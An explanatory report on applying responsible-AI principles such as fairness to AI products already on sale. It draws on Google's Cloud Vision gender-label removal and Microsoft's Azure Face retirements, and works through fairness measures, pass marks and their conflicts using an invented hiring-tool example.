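# Applying responsible-AI principles to systems already in commercial use

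## What responsible-AI principles ask and what changes once a product has customers

Responsible-AI principles are published statements of the values that a company or public body wants its AI to meet, such as fairness, transparency and accountability. Many companies wrote theirs when they already had AI products on sale, and then had to work out what the commitments meant for those products. A small example is Google's Cloud Vision API, which returns labels for the contents of images that customers' software sends it. According to Google Cloud's *Vision release notes*, the service went on general release on 18 May 2017. Google announced its seven AI principles on 7 June 2018, as 9to5Google (2018) reported, and the second was "Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias". On 19 February 2020 the Vision API stopped labelling people "man" or "woman" and began returning neutral labels such as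 "person". Google said it made the change because nobody can infer a person's gender from appearance, and to bring the service into line with its second principle.

A retrofit is a change that a company makes to a deployed system, meaning one that customers or staff already rely on, to bring it into line with a principle that played no part in its design. Google's retrofit of the Vision API was easy because the company could remove two gender labels from the output and leave the rest of the service alone. Microsoft later removed gender and several other attributes from its own facial-analysis service. Correcting a tool that favours men when ranking job applicants is harder because there is no label to delete. Its maker has to find out where the preference comes from, decide how large a difference between groups is too large, and alter the product while employers are using it.

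### The common principles and their origin

Most sets of responsible-AI principles date from the same few years. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) covers 200 guidelines and policy documents from 37 countries, of which 129 came out between 2017 and 2019, including 61 in 2018. Governments and private companies together produced nearly half of the 200 documents.

Responsible-AI principles use a fairly uniform vocabulary. According to a summary by Corrêa and colleagues, an earlier review of 36 prominent documents by Fjeld and colleagues found fairness in all of them, privacy and accountability in 97%, transparency or explainability in 94%, and safety or security in 81%. Fairness means that a system should not treat people worse because of characteristics such as race or sex. Privacy gives people a say over the use of their personal data, including its use in training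 an AI model. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation answers for what the system does. Transparency covers telling people that they are dealing with AI and explaining its output in a way they can follow. Safety means that the system works properly in normal use and does no unreasonable harm when misused in ways its makers could have foreseen.

In May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted similar ideas in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Some of the wording is nearly specific enough to use as a requirement. Under the transparency principle,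 for example, people adversely affected by an AI system should get enough information to challenge its output.

Responsible-AI documents often use the same words but differ considerably in what they require. A 2020 review of 116 documents for the Council of Europe, the human-rights organisation, found no principle common to all of them and sharp differences over what to do in practice. (Fjeld and colleagues probably found fairness in 100% of their documents because they chose prominent ones and grouped related ideas into broad themes.) Corrêa and colleagues cite one document that ties fairness to AI that provides social and economic opportunities for all, and another that defines it as AI that does not unjustly harm anyone. A lender could satisfy the second definition by removing a bias against some applicants and still fall well short of the first. Emphasis also varies with the publisher.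 Governments wrote most often about transparency, civil-society groups about fairness, and private companies about reliability. Reliability is also the principle closest to ordinary product quality, so companies already had the most reason to pursue it.

In the same collection, 98% of the documents were soft law, meaning guidance that creates no legal duty. Only 2% of the documents included practical tools for applying the principles.

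Many principles arrived after the products. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that they were a response to the spread of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, into sensitive uses before anyone understood it well, and to the scandals that followed. In 2016 journalists reported that COMPAS, software that US courts used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, wrongly rated Black people as high-risk almost twice as often as white people. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and the public learned that Cambridge Analytica had used personal data without consent to target political advertising. Corrêa and colleagues did not test whether such events prompted the principles, but the timing fits. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, give 2018 as the year most technology companies became active in the field.

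Google's leaders began drafting AI principles in response to employees' objections to Project Maven, an existing contract with the US Department of Defense. Google did not renew the contract, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) by EPIC, a US privacy organisation.

Principles also change while products stay on sale. Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) reported that on 4 February 2025 Google dropped its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which included weapons. Google kept its commitment on bias in a different form. A version captured in September 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, still included a promise of safeguards to "avoid unfair bias". Anyone checking a product against its maker's principles therefore has to ask which version applies.

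### Providers, deployers and the life of a system

Responsibility for a commercial AI system usually falls on more than one organisation. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, defines two of the roles, provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, for payment or free of charge. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. For example, a software company that sells a tool for screening job applicants is a provider, and an employer that uses the tool is a deployer.

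Real supply chains are longer than that. The Act also recognises a "downstream provider", which builds someone else's AI model into its own system. The screening company may well rent a language model from a large laboratory, so three organisations stand between the original training data and a rejected applicant. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes how an organisation can take on another's role under Article 25, on the idea that whoever controls a system should be accountable for it.

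This division matters because each party tends to have only part of what it needs to follow a principle. The provider knows how it trained the model but may never see the people its customers use it on. The deployer, which does see them, often cannot inspect or change the model.

The OECD divides an AI system's life into stages: planning and design, collecting and processing data, building a model or adapting an existing one, testing, making the system available, operating and monitoring it, and retiring it. Teams often go back a step, and an operator may decide to retire a system at any point while it is running. Under EU law, a product's life can end through withdrawal, which stops further supply, or recall, which takes back or disables systems that deployers already have.

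Most writing about responsible AI concentrates on the early stages, when a team can still choose its data and design freely. The OECD's member countries paid more attention to later stages when they revised the OECD AI Principles in 2024. They added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways, and they asked for co-operation with suppliers and users throughout the system's life.

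### What differs once a system is live

The general problem is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Its best-known line, quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), is "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Collingridge added that by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's effects to say what to control. Later the effects are visible, but people and firms have arranged their affairs around the technology and have an interest in keeping it as it is.

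Customers are the most obvious of these interests, and the Vision API's history shows how much they depend on small details. When Google upgraded one of the service's models, it usually let customers test the new version for a period, often 90 days, and then keep using the old one for a while longer. In May 2020 it gave them about six weeks to move from its old text-recognition models to new ones meant as an improvement. By 11 June it had extended the deadline to 15 November, "based on customer feedback", to give them more time to adapt. In December 2023 even a new way of reporting hyphens at the ends of lines needed a notice with sample output, because customers had written software that relied on the old way. The entry on gender labels, by contrast, offers no period of overlap and no old version to fall back on. A provider that gives customers time to adjust also keeps the behaviour it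 has judged wrong running for longer, and Google chose not to give them that time for those two labels.

Contracts also limit what a provider can change. Google told customers in several upgrade notices that the programming interface and the service level agreement (the contract terms on how reliably a service must run) would not change. If a retrofit removes something a customer is paying for, the provider may have to renegotiate, offer a substitute or wait for the contract to run out. Google ended its part in Project Maven by letting its contract lapse.

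At the design stage, a team worried about bias can gather different data or have the model predict something else. After release, those decisions are built into the model, and undoing them can mean training and testing it again. The people who made them may have left, and records of them may never have existed. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how to build responsible-AI principles into production systems. According to the review, an audit may draw on evidence including where the data came from, how the team configured the training and what the system decided in use. It lists limited logging and problems with documentation among the practical barriers. Where a supplier holds the model, a company may have no right to see the records that do exist.

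A live system can also get worse without anyone changing it. Its accuracy falls as applicants, prices and habits drift away from the data its model was trained on. Nirujan and colleagues note that the usual dashboards may show nothing wrong, because processor and memory use stay normal while the answers get worse. A product that passed a fairness test at release may fail it two years later.

Despite these drawbacks, putting a system on sale has one large advantage, which is that outsiders can test what it does. A few months before Google removed its gender labels, researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder tested facial-analysis services from Amazon, Clarifai, Microsoft and others. VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API* reports that the services correctly classified more than 95% of the cisgender people in the test. But they labelled 38% of trans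 men as women, and they were wrong about 100% of people with no gender identity. The last figure suggests that the labels themselves need to change, because a service that can only answer "man" or "woman" will be wrong about anyone who is neither, however much its maker improves the model.

Controlling a technology after it is in wide use has worked fairly well in other fields. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of cars, which manufacturers sold by the millions before regulators made them less polluting. Such efforts have worked best where the mechanism of harm was well understood, as with exhaust fumes, and less well where the harm depends on how people respond to a technology or where its capabilities are broad and hard to define. AI products can cause both kinds of harm. A wrong gender label is a simple fault with a known cause, but a recommendation system's effect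 on its users' beliefs is far more complex. Late control also works only if the damage in the meantime is tolerable. Correcting a biased tool does not help applicants it has already rejected unless someone reopens their cases.

### The gap between principle and practice

The principle-practice gap is the difference between what an organisation says its AI will respect and what its systems and staff do. Google called its 2018 principles "concrete standards" for its research and products. But in the principle on bias, it conceded that telling fair from unfair bias is "not always simple", and it included no measure or threshold. Twenty months after publishing that principle, Google removed two labels that it judged to conflict with it.

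Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, counted more than 20 firms that had published principles or policies by 2019. Some included a mechanism, such as the ethics steering committee and advisory panel that the software company SAP proposed. Others only stated a commitment, as the Finnish consultancy Futurice did when it promised to "avoid creating or reinforcing bias". Schiff and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty of applying principles to how companies divide work. Engineers are responsible for the quality of a particular product, managers are responsible for revenue, and the ethicists a company consults may have no real say, so nobody deals with a harm that falls outside these jobs. The researchers also blame the complexity of AI's effects, the distance between technical and social disciplines, company norms, and an oversupply of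 tools that nobody has tested enough to recommend.

A harsher explanation is ethics washing, the use of ethical commitments to improve a reputation or avert regulation without changing conduct. Schiff and colleagues accept that this may be true of some firms but prefer a more charitable reading, in which a company is a coalition of people with different aims and its principles come from both genuine concern and commercial calculation. The two readings are hard to tell apart from outside because both fit a company that has published a principle but not yet changed its product.

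Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, reject the idea of a gap between principles and practice. They interviewed 14 people who design, evaluate or govern AI systems against human trafficking, and found that people with sincere commitments still disagreed about which problems were ethical ones and what to do about them. They argue that a principle's meaning develops as staff work with particular data, users and constraints, rather than being settled beforehand. The Vision API supports this to some extent, because the words "unfair bias" don't settle whether a photograph may carry the label "woman", and somebody at Google had to decide that it may not. But the interviewees worked in an unusual field with a strong shared purpose, and the makers of most commercial products have no such purpose to unite them. A person whom a product turns down for a job or a loan also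 has a fair claim to know whether it does what its maker promised, however the meaning of that promise developed.

The gap between principles and practice has persisted. *Responsible AI* (2026) counts more than 160 published sets of principles but finds that organisations still lack concrete guidance. Nirujan and colleagues found many proposed designs for closing the gap and far fewer trials under realistic working conditions. For a product that already has customers, several practical questions remain. What result would count as failing the principle, and who has to act on it? How much of the system can its provider still change, and who bears the cost? How can an outsider tell whether a company is slowly correcting a product or has only published a promise? Have audits and laws changed what products on sale do, or mainly what companies write about them?

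## Turning a principle into a test that a working system can fail

A promise to avoid unfair bias does not specify what result would break it. To operationalise the principle for a particular product, someone has to decide what unfair bias means there, how to measure it, what score counts as a pass, which data to test on, who is responsible for the result and what that person must do if the product fails. Reasonable people can differ on each of these decisions, and the same product can pass or fail depending on what they choose.

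In an invented example, a software company sells a hiring tool to an employer, who uses it to pick applicants for interview. The company has promised that its AI will be fair. In one year the employer receives 1,000 applications from group A and 500 from group B. The tool selects 300 people from group A and 105 from group B.

### Choosing a meaning and a measure

"Fair" could mean that the tool selects people from both groups at similar rates. The usual measure for this is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group:

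impact ratio = (selected in B ÷ applicants in B) ÷ (selected in A ÷ applicants in A)

For this tool it is 0.21 ÷ 0.30, or 0.70.

"Fair" could also mean that a qualified person has the same chance of selection in either group. The computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed this measure in 2016 under the name equal opportunity. A tool meets it when:

qualified people selected in A ÷ qualified people in A = qualified people selected in B ÷ qualified people in B

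Suppose 400 applicants in group A and 150 in group B are qualified, and the tool selects 240 and 90 of them, respectively. It selects exactly 60% of the qualified applicants in each group, so it passes the test.

The choice between these measures depends largely on how the company interprets the difference in the share of applicants who are qualified, 40% in group A and 30% in group B. If it takes the difference as given, equal opportunity looks like the right measure. If it suspects that the difference comes from unequal schooling or a skewed idea of what counts as qualified, equal opportunity may not be enough, because a tool can pass that test and still reproduce the old disadvantage in the new workforce.

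Companies typically leave this choice to data scientists, although people who work in hiring may know better which biases matter. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a fairness-assessment tool with human-resources specialists and tested it with 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. The researchers conclude that people without technical training can use such a tool to identify biases, but that the tool needs to check whether users understand the measures before they make higher-stakes decisions.

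Many teams never make the choice. In interviews for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), 11 of 26 practitioners reported using ordinary performance measures as a stand-in for fairness, and only three reported using explicit fairness metrics. Relying on accuracy can mislead a team. In the hiring example, qualified people do no better in group B than in group A, but a team that compared accuracy would conclude that the tool serves group B better, because it makes the correct decision on 85% of applicants in group B and 78% in group A. Part of this difference arises because a larger share of group B is unqualified, and the tool is better at rejecting unqualified people than at selecting qualified ones. The rest arises because the tool wrongly selects a smaller share of the unqualified people in group B.

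### Setting a pass mark

The hiring tool fails because its impact ratio is 0.70, below the customary pass mark of 0.80. That mark comes from the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting employers whose selection methods might discriminate.

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that computer scientists have mistaken this rule of thumb for the law. Disparate impact is the US legal term for a practice that disadvantages a protected group without intending to discriminate. A court first looks for statistical evidence of it, using a suitable comparison population. The employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity, and the parties may argue over whether a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same purpose. Watkins and colleagues say that a ratio below four-fifths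 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, and that courts give more weight to statistical significance, meaning whether chance could plausibly explain the difference.

Chance is very unlikely to explain the hiring tool's gap between 30% and 21%. If the tool treated the groups alike, a gap that large would appear in only about two of every 10,000 samples of this size. But suppose a small firm selects six of 20 applicants from group A and two of 10 from group B. Its impact ratio is 0.67, which is worse than the tool's, yet selecting one more applicant from group B would raise it to 1.00. Judged only against a pass mark of 0.80, the small firm would look worse than the tool, even though there is almost no evidence that it treats the groups differently.

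Watkins and colleagues point out that the ratio also changes when it is calculated from rejections instead of selections. The tool rejects 70% of group A and 79% of group B, and 0.70 ÷ 0.79 is 0.89, which looks like a comfortable pass. They also criticise the version of the rule used in fairness software, which always divides by the majority group's rate, whereas the original rule divides by the highest rate. Both versions give the same result for this tool because group A is both the larger group and the most-selected one. When a smaller group has the highest selection rate, the software version can miss that the majority is selected at a much lower rate.

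Equal opportunity has no standard pass mark. A live system can't be expected to achieve exact equality, so the company has to choose how large a gap between groups it will tolerate, perhaps five percentage points, and explain its choice. Public rules do not always provide a threshold. New York City's bias-audit law, for example, requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no minimum.

### Choosing the test data

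Someone also has to decide whom to count. Watkins and colleagues give the example of women firefighters in Brooklyn. A lawyer could compare their number with the population of Brooklyn, which they serve, or of all New York City, where the applicants come from. Some discrimination claims have failed because the comparison population was too broad. With the hiring tool, counting applicants leaves out anyone the job advertisement discouraged from applying.

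Testing for equal opportunity is harder because it requires knowing who was qualified. An employer learns how well people do a job only by hiring them, and the tool rejected 1,095 applicants. The figures of 400 and 150 qualified applicants must therefore come from someone's judgement, such as recruiters' ratings of the application forms. Suppose the recruiters marked people down for career breaks and so overlooked 30 good applicants in group B, all of whom the tool also rejected. The tool then selected 90 of the 180 qualified people in that group, or 50%, and fails a test it had seemed to pass perfectly.

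### Naming an owner and an action

A failed test changes nothing unless somebody has to respond to it. US lenders have the longest experience with this, because they have had a legal duty not to discriminate for about 50 years and have used algorithms to decide who gets credit for most of that time. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about how lenders meet that duty. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a designated fair-lending team.

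Lenders often start by rating each model's risk, which is higher the closer the model's output gets to a customer. Staff check the model's inputs for characteristics such as race and for variables that stand in for them. Some lenders sort variables into red, yellow and green lists. Models may not use red variables, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible link to credit. Lenders also test the riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, for disparate impact. After 50 years of practice, the choice of tests still varies widely from lender to lender.

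Black and colleagues found that the main driver of this work was supervision by government examiners, who can inspect a lender without a complaint. In employment, the federal enforcement agency instead relies almost entirely on complaints from people who believe an employer has discriminated against them, but rejected applicants rarely see enough to suspect a hiring tool. Lending rules have also weakened since the interviews. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate-impact liability from its main fair-lending regulation, although courts have consistently found that the underlying statute prohibits disparate impact.

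The hiring tool's provider would have to set up its own version of this. It might make one product manager responsible for the impact ratio, require a check every six months, and let that manager suspend the tool for any type of job where the ratio drops below 0.80. But the employer holds the applicants' records and only the provider can change the model, so their contract has to cover who runs the test, who sees the result and who pays for the repair. A contract signed before the provider adopted its principles probably covers none of this.

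### When fairness measures conflict

Suppose the provider responds to the failed ratio with a change that selects 15 more people from group B, 10 of them qualified.

| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Selected | 300 | 105 | 120 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 21% | 24% |
| Impact ratio | – | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 150 | 150 |
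| Qualified applicants selected | 240 | 90 | 100 |
| Selection rate among the qualified | 60% | 60% | 66.7% |
| Selection rate among the unqualified | 10% | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 80% | 85.7% | 83.3% |

The tool now reaches the four-fifths mark but no longer meets equal opportunity, because a qualified person has a better chance in group B than in group A. A court might also object to the gap between 30% and 24%. Random variation alone would produce a gap that large only about 1.5 times in 100, below the five in 100 that statisticians commonly use as the cutoff for significance.

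The tool could pass both tests with these applicants. If all 15 extra people were unqualified, the ratio would reach 0.80 and the selection rate among the qualified would stay at 60% in each group, though no employer would want that. It would be better to reject 38 of the unqualified people the tool now selects from group A. Group A's selection rate would fall to 26.2%, the impact ratio would rise just above 0.80, and the selection rate among qualified people would stay the same. This requires a model that is more accurate for group A. But accuracy doesn't always help with the ratio. A perfect tool, which selected every qualified person and nobody else, would select 40% of group A and 30% of group B, and would fail the four-fifths test with a ratio of 0.75.

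Some combinations of measures are impossible to satisfy exactly. For each group, let p be the share of applicants who are qualified, t the share of qualified applicants whom the tool selects, and f the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects. The group's overall selection rate is then f + p(t − f). If t and f are the same in both groups, the difference between the groups' selection rates is:

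(p in A − p in B) × (t − f)

If a tool selects qualified people at the same rate in each group, and unqualified people at the same rate in each group, its overall selection rates can be equal in only two cases. Either the groups have equal shares of qualified people, or the tool selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

Another conflict involves how much a selection tells the employer. Let v be the share of selected people who are qualified. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that these quantities are tied together:

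f = t × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

If p differs between two groups, then t, f and v cannot all be the same in both, as long as the tool makes some correct selections and some mistaken ones. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for tools that give scores instead of yes-or-no answers. They considered three demands: that a given score correspond to the same probability of being qualified in each group, that qualified people have the same average score in each group, and that unqualified people do too. All three can hold only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people or the tool predicts perfectly.

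The dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, was largely about which measure of fairness to use. Journalists objected that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its maker answered that a high rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true because the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differed. When those rates differ, exact equality on both measures is generally impossible, but a company that accepts some tolerance can often come close on several measures at once. It still has to decide in advance which measure takes priority when it can't.

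US law restricts how a company can deal with the conflict. The simplest way to select 15 more people from group B is to lower the score its members need. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, has forbidden employers to adjust scores, use different cut-off scores or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban covers selection for hiring and promotion, and it makes no exception for an employer that wants to improve its impact ratio. If groups A and B are men and women, for example, the employer cannot use a separate cut-off for each. Some fairness software still offers methods that set a different threshold for each group, which *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) describes as direct discrimination. The provider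 can lower the cut-off for everyone, or drop an input that does little to predict performance and mostly hurts group B. It is less settled how far the provider may go in choosing a model because of its effect on racial balance.

### What makes a live system harder to test

All these calculations require the employer to know which group each applicant belongs to, and often it does not. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and report that restrictions on collecting demographic data make it hard for companies to recruit people from particular groups to evaluate their products, and that lenders face limits on both collecting and using such data.

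Partial data can mislead as well. Suppose 100 of the 500 applicants in group B leave the question about their group blank, and everyone else answers. If the tool selected 30 of those 100, the recorded selection rate for group B is 75 out of 400 and the recorded impact ratio is 0.63. If it selected only five of them, the recorded rate is 100 out of 400 and the recorded ratio is 0.83, which is a pass. The tool's real ratio is 0.70 in both cases, and the employer can't tell whether the missing answers have raised or lowered its figure.

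The people who use a product also change after its release. If the employer advertises in new places and the qualified share of group B rises from 30% to 45%, the tool's impact ratio climbs from 0.70 to 0.98, while the tool treats qualified and unqualified people exactly as before. If the qualified share falls to 20% instead, the ratio drops to 0.51. Equal opportunity stays at 60% throughout. A manager who watches only the ratio could wrongly think the provider had fixed the tool, or blame the provider for a problem with the recruitment campaign. When Balayn and colleagues asked 30 practitioners about the limits of fairness methods, only 20% mentioned this kind of change, even though it is a well-known technical problem.

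A more basic difficulty with generative AI, which writes text or makes images, is that there may be no selection rates to compare. A tool that summarizes each applicant for a recruiter, for example, doesn't select or reject anyone. One summary may be warmer than another, mention a career break or leave out a qualification, and there is no single correct summary to compare them with. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners struggle to define "fair output" for such systems, because there are so many possible outputs and it is often unclear which groups they affect. Standard fairness software mostly deals with classification, and people who work on chatbots told researchers that they needed ways to assess whole conversations, including their tone.

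The provider of the summary-writing tool could change the name on otherwise identical applications, generate several summaries for each version and have people rate them without seeing the names. It could then compare the ratings, but somebody would have to choose which qualities to rate. Alternatively, it could measure which applicants recruiters invite after reading the summaries. That would let it calculate an impact ratio, though the ratio would reflect the recruiters' biases as well as the tool's.

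### How practitioners use fairness toolkits

Fairness toolkits are free software packages that calculate measures such as these and offer ways to reduce the differences between groups. Two of the best known are Fairlearn, originally from Microsoft, and IBM's AI Fairness 360. These toolkits save a lot of programming, and several studies have examined what happens when practitioners use them.

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng and colleagues had 11 practitioners think aloud while working with toolkits. Participants who thought of sex as a sensitive feature tried to deal with bias simply by removing that feature from the data or ignoring it. In the hiring tool this would probably do little, because career breaks, hobbies and school names can indicate a person's group. And if the provider deletes the feature, nobody can calculate the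 0.70 any more. Balayn and colleagues point out that participants in studies of this kind also often recast their problem to suit the toolkit. For instance, an employer that wants a ranked list might turn the ranking into a yes-or-no decision because the software expects one. The impact ratio would then depend on the cutoff the employer chose.

Balayn and colleagues gave 30 practitioners a hospital's patient data and asked them to investigate whether machine learning could predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. The 10 who had no practical experience with fairness methods did the first task without a toolkit, then had a tutorial on one and did a similar task. The toolkits did some good. Before the tutorial, these practitioners did not think of fairness unprompted, but afterwards they discussed whether their models might be unfair and how to correct them.

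But 12 of the 30 participants ran every measure in the toolkits without considering what it meant, and declared a model satisfactory once certain measures, often picked arbitrarily, reached certain values. This was much more common among beginners (six of 10) than among the most experienced (two of 11). Practitioners who had discussed fairness with researchers or with colleagues from other fields chose measures to suit the case, while half of those who had learned the measures mainly from code looked at all of them without reflecting on their meaning. One participant said that for many companies fairness is "just a small checkbox". The participants were volunteers working on set tasks, so the proportions may differ in companies generally.

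The hiring tool passes the equal opportunity test but fails the four-fifths test. It is more accurate for group B, and it selects unqualified people from group A more than twice as often as unqualified people from group B. Someone who wants to report a favorable result can therefore choose a measure that gives one.

Even with better software, teams still have to choose how to measure fairness. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) summarises interviews with 33 practitioners in 10 teams at three organisations, who struggled to select measures and prepare data, and had too little contact with the people concerned. Deng and colleagues report that before 2023 fairness testing mostly depended on motivated individuals or followed a public incident, while more recent studies describe set procedures and specialist staff. However, more than 120 of the 161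 studies they reviewed found that even people with responsible-AI duties often lacked the expertise for them. Some still did not understand the difference between disparate impact and equal opportunity, although the choice between these measures determines whether the hiring tool passes.

### Mittelstadt's argument that principles are not enough

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI, and many had converged on something close to the four principles of medical ethics: respect patients' autonomy, do good, avoid harm and act justly. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued that principles have helped medicine because of four supports that AI development lacks.

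Doctors and patients share the aim of improving the patient's health, and the law requires doctors to put the patient's interests first. AI companies, however, owe their main duty to shareholders. With the hiring tool, the provider wants sales, the employer wants good staff quickly and the applicants want a fair chance, but nobody has a professional duty to put the applicants first. Hospitals and drug companies need money too, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients for profit, and that most AI companies face no comparable regulation.

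Medicine has also had a long time to work out what a good doctor does. Its codes have grown detailed, and the profession has revised them after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never see the effects of their decisions, so they have few shared norms for interpreting a word like "fair", which people can sincerely understand in conflicting ways.

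Hospitals also have ethics committees, precedents and review by colleagues to turn a principle into a decision about a case, but Mittelstadt found no proven equivalent for commercial AI. Every step from a principle to a technical requirement involves a new value judgement that needs its own justification, so agreeing on the principle does not mean agreeing on the requirement. Everyone may agree that the hiring tool should be fair without agreeing to the 0.80 threshold or to the recruiters' idea of a qualified applicant.

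A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, and an injured patient can sue. Most software engineers need no licence, and their professional bodies can do no more than expel them. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that found that having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

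Mittelstadt concludes that agreement on principles hides deep disagreement and cannot by itself make AI trustworthy. His proposed remedies include licensing developers of high-risk systems and giving researchers more access to commercial development.

The conclusion is hard to dispute as worded because, as Mittelstadt acknowledges, principles alone do not guarantee ethical medicine either. The claim worth testing is that principles will have little effect on AI without something like medicine's four supports, and the lenders are a partial counterexample. A bank does not owe a borrower what a doctor owes a patient, and its data scientists do not share a long professional history. Yet every covered lender in the study by Black and colleagues had people whose job was to look for discrimination. Examiners with the power to inspect seem to have made up for the lack of a common aim and professional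 history. This suggests that accountability matters most of the four, though the interviews cannot show how much discrimination the lenders' tests prevented.

Mittelstadt was also describing the field as it was in 2019. Fairness specialists and regular testing have since become more common, so the claim about missing norms and methods is less true now, though the toolkit studies suggest it is still partly true. Developers can now calculate a fairness measure in minutes, but many have no agreed way to decide whether it is the right one.

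### Whether "gap" is the right word

Mittelstadt's argument and the idea of operationalisation seem to rest on the assumption that a principle exists first and practice then follows it more or less faithfully. Do-Ngoc and Carmel reject that assumption, holding that principles gain their meaning in practice.

In the 14 anti-trafficking interviews, two interviewees understood privacy differently. One worked for an organisation that ran a chatbot for people who might be victims of exploitation. The designers assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has no accounts, resets after two hours without activity and includes a button for leaving quickly. The other, an investigator, combined data from many sources to find exploitation, and thought of privacy mainly as keeping that data secure. The digital traces that the designers worried could expose a victim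 could also help the investigator find one. Both wanted to protect exploited people, but a published promise to "respect privacy" would not have settled what either should build.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel also distinguish four points at which an ethical concern can get lost. With the hiring tool, staff may never think to compare the groups. They may see the 0.70 but decide that a delivery date matters more. They may want to correct it but lack the authority. Or they may correct it, then lose the correction when the next version of the model replaces this one. Training in ethics might help in the first case but would not help an engineer who already understands the problem and has no permission to fix it.

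Their objection fits part of the hiring example well. Suppose the recruiters notice that they have been marking people down for career breaks, decide that this was wrong and recognise the 30 good applicants they had missed in group B. The tool's equal-opportunity figure for that group then drops from 60% to 50%. The recruiters have learned something about what fairness required from the applications themselves, and nobody had betrayed the principle before that.

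The idea that meanings develop in practice fits less well once the provider has committed itself to a test. If it has told customers that the impact ratio will be at least 0.80 and the ratio is 0.70, "gap" describes the difference well. The provider could even use the idea to avoid failing, by announcing that fairness now means equal opportunity and passing the same day without changing the product. The change might be sincere, since there are good arguments for equal opportunity. An outsider could judge that better by knowing when the provider made the change, who asked for it and whether the provider had already seen the results.

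Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend keeping such records, including the assumptions developers made, the trade-offs they negotiated and the alternatives they rejected. Their study can't show whether these records lead to better products, because they relied on what interviewees told them, did not watch systems in use and did not interview survivors of trafficking. The hiring tool's provider could also keep publishing both measures after choosing one as its pass mark, so that the 0.70 would stay public even if the provider later changed its choice.

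## Ways to change a system after its release

After the hypothetical hiring tool fails its fairness test, its provider still has to decide what to change. It could retrain the model, lower the cut-off score, ask recruiters to check some of the rejections, or stop selling the tool. These options differ in cost and speed, and each leaves part of the problem unsolved.

Routine maintenance helps a system do what its makers already wanted, whereas a retrofit applies a principle they had not built in. The change log for Azure Face, a Microsoft service that analyses faces in customers' images, has examples of both. In March 2017 Microsoft added a function that infers people's emotions, and in May 2018 it improved the one that infers gender. Both were routine changes. The retrofit came in June 2022, when Microsoft retired both functions because it no longer thought it should offer them to customers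 in general.

The size of a change does not show which type it is. Microsoft will close Azure's whole Image Analysis service in September 2028, a much bigger change than dropping a few facial attributes. But it is treating the closure as an ordinary retirement, with support until the last day and advice on moving to other services.

A redesign gives the product a new purpose or a new basic way of working. If the provider turned the hiring tool into one that only schedules interviews, it would be a different product with no impact ratio to correct. The line between a redesign and a large retrofit is vague, but it can matter because a substantial modification may bring new legal duties.

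### What each kind of change can reach

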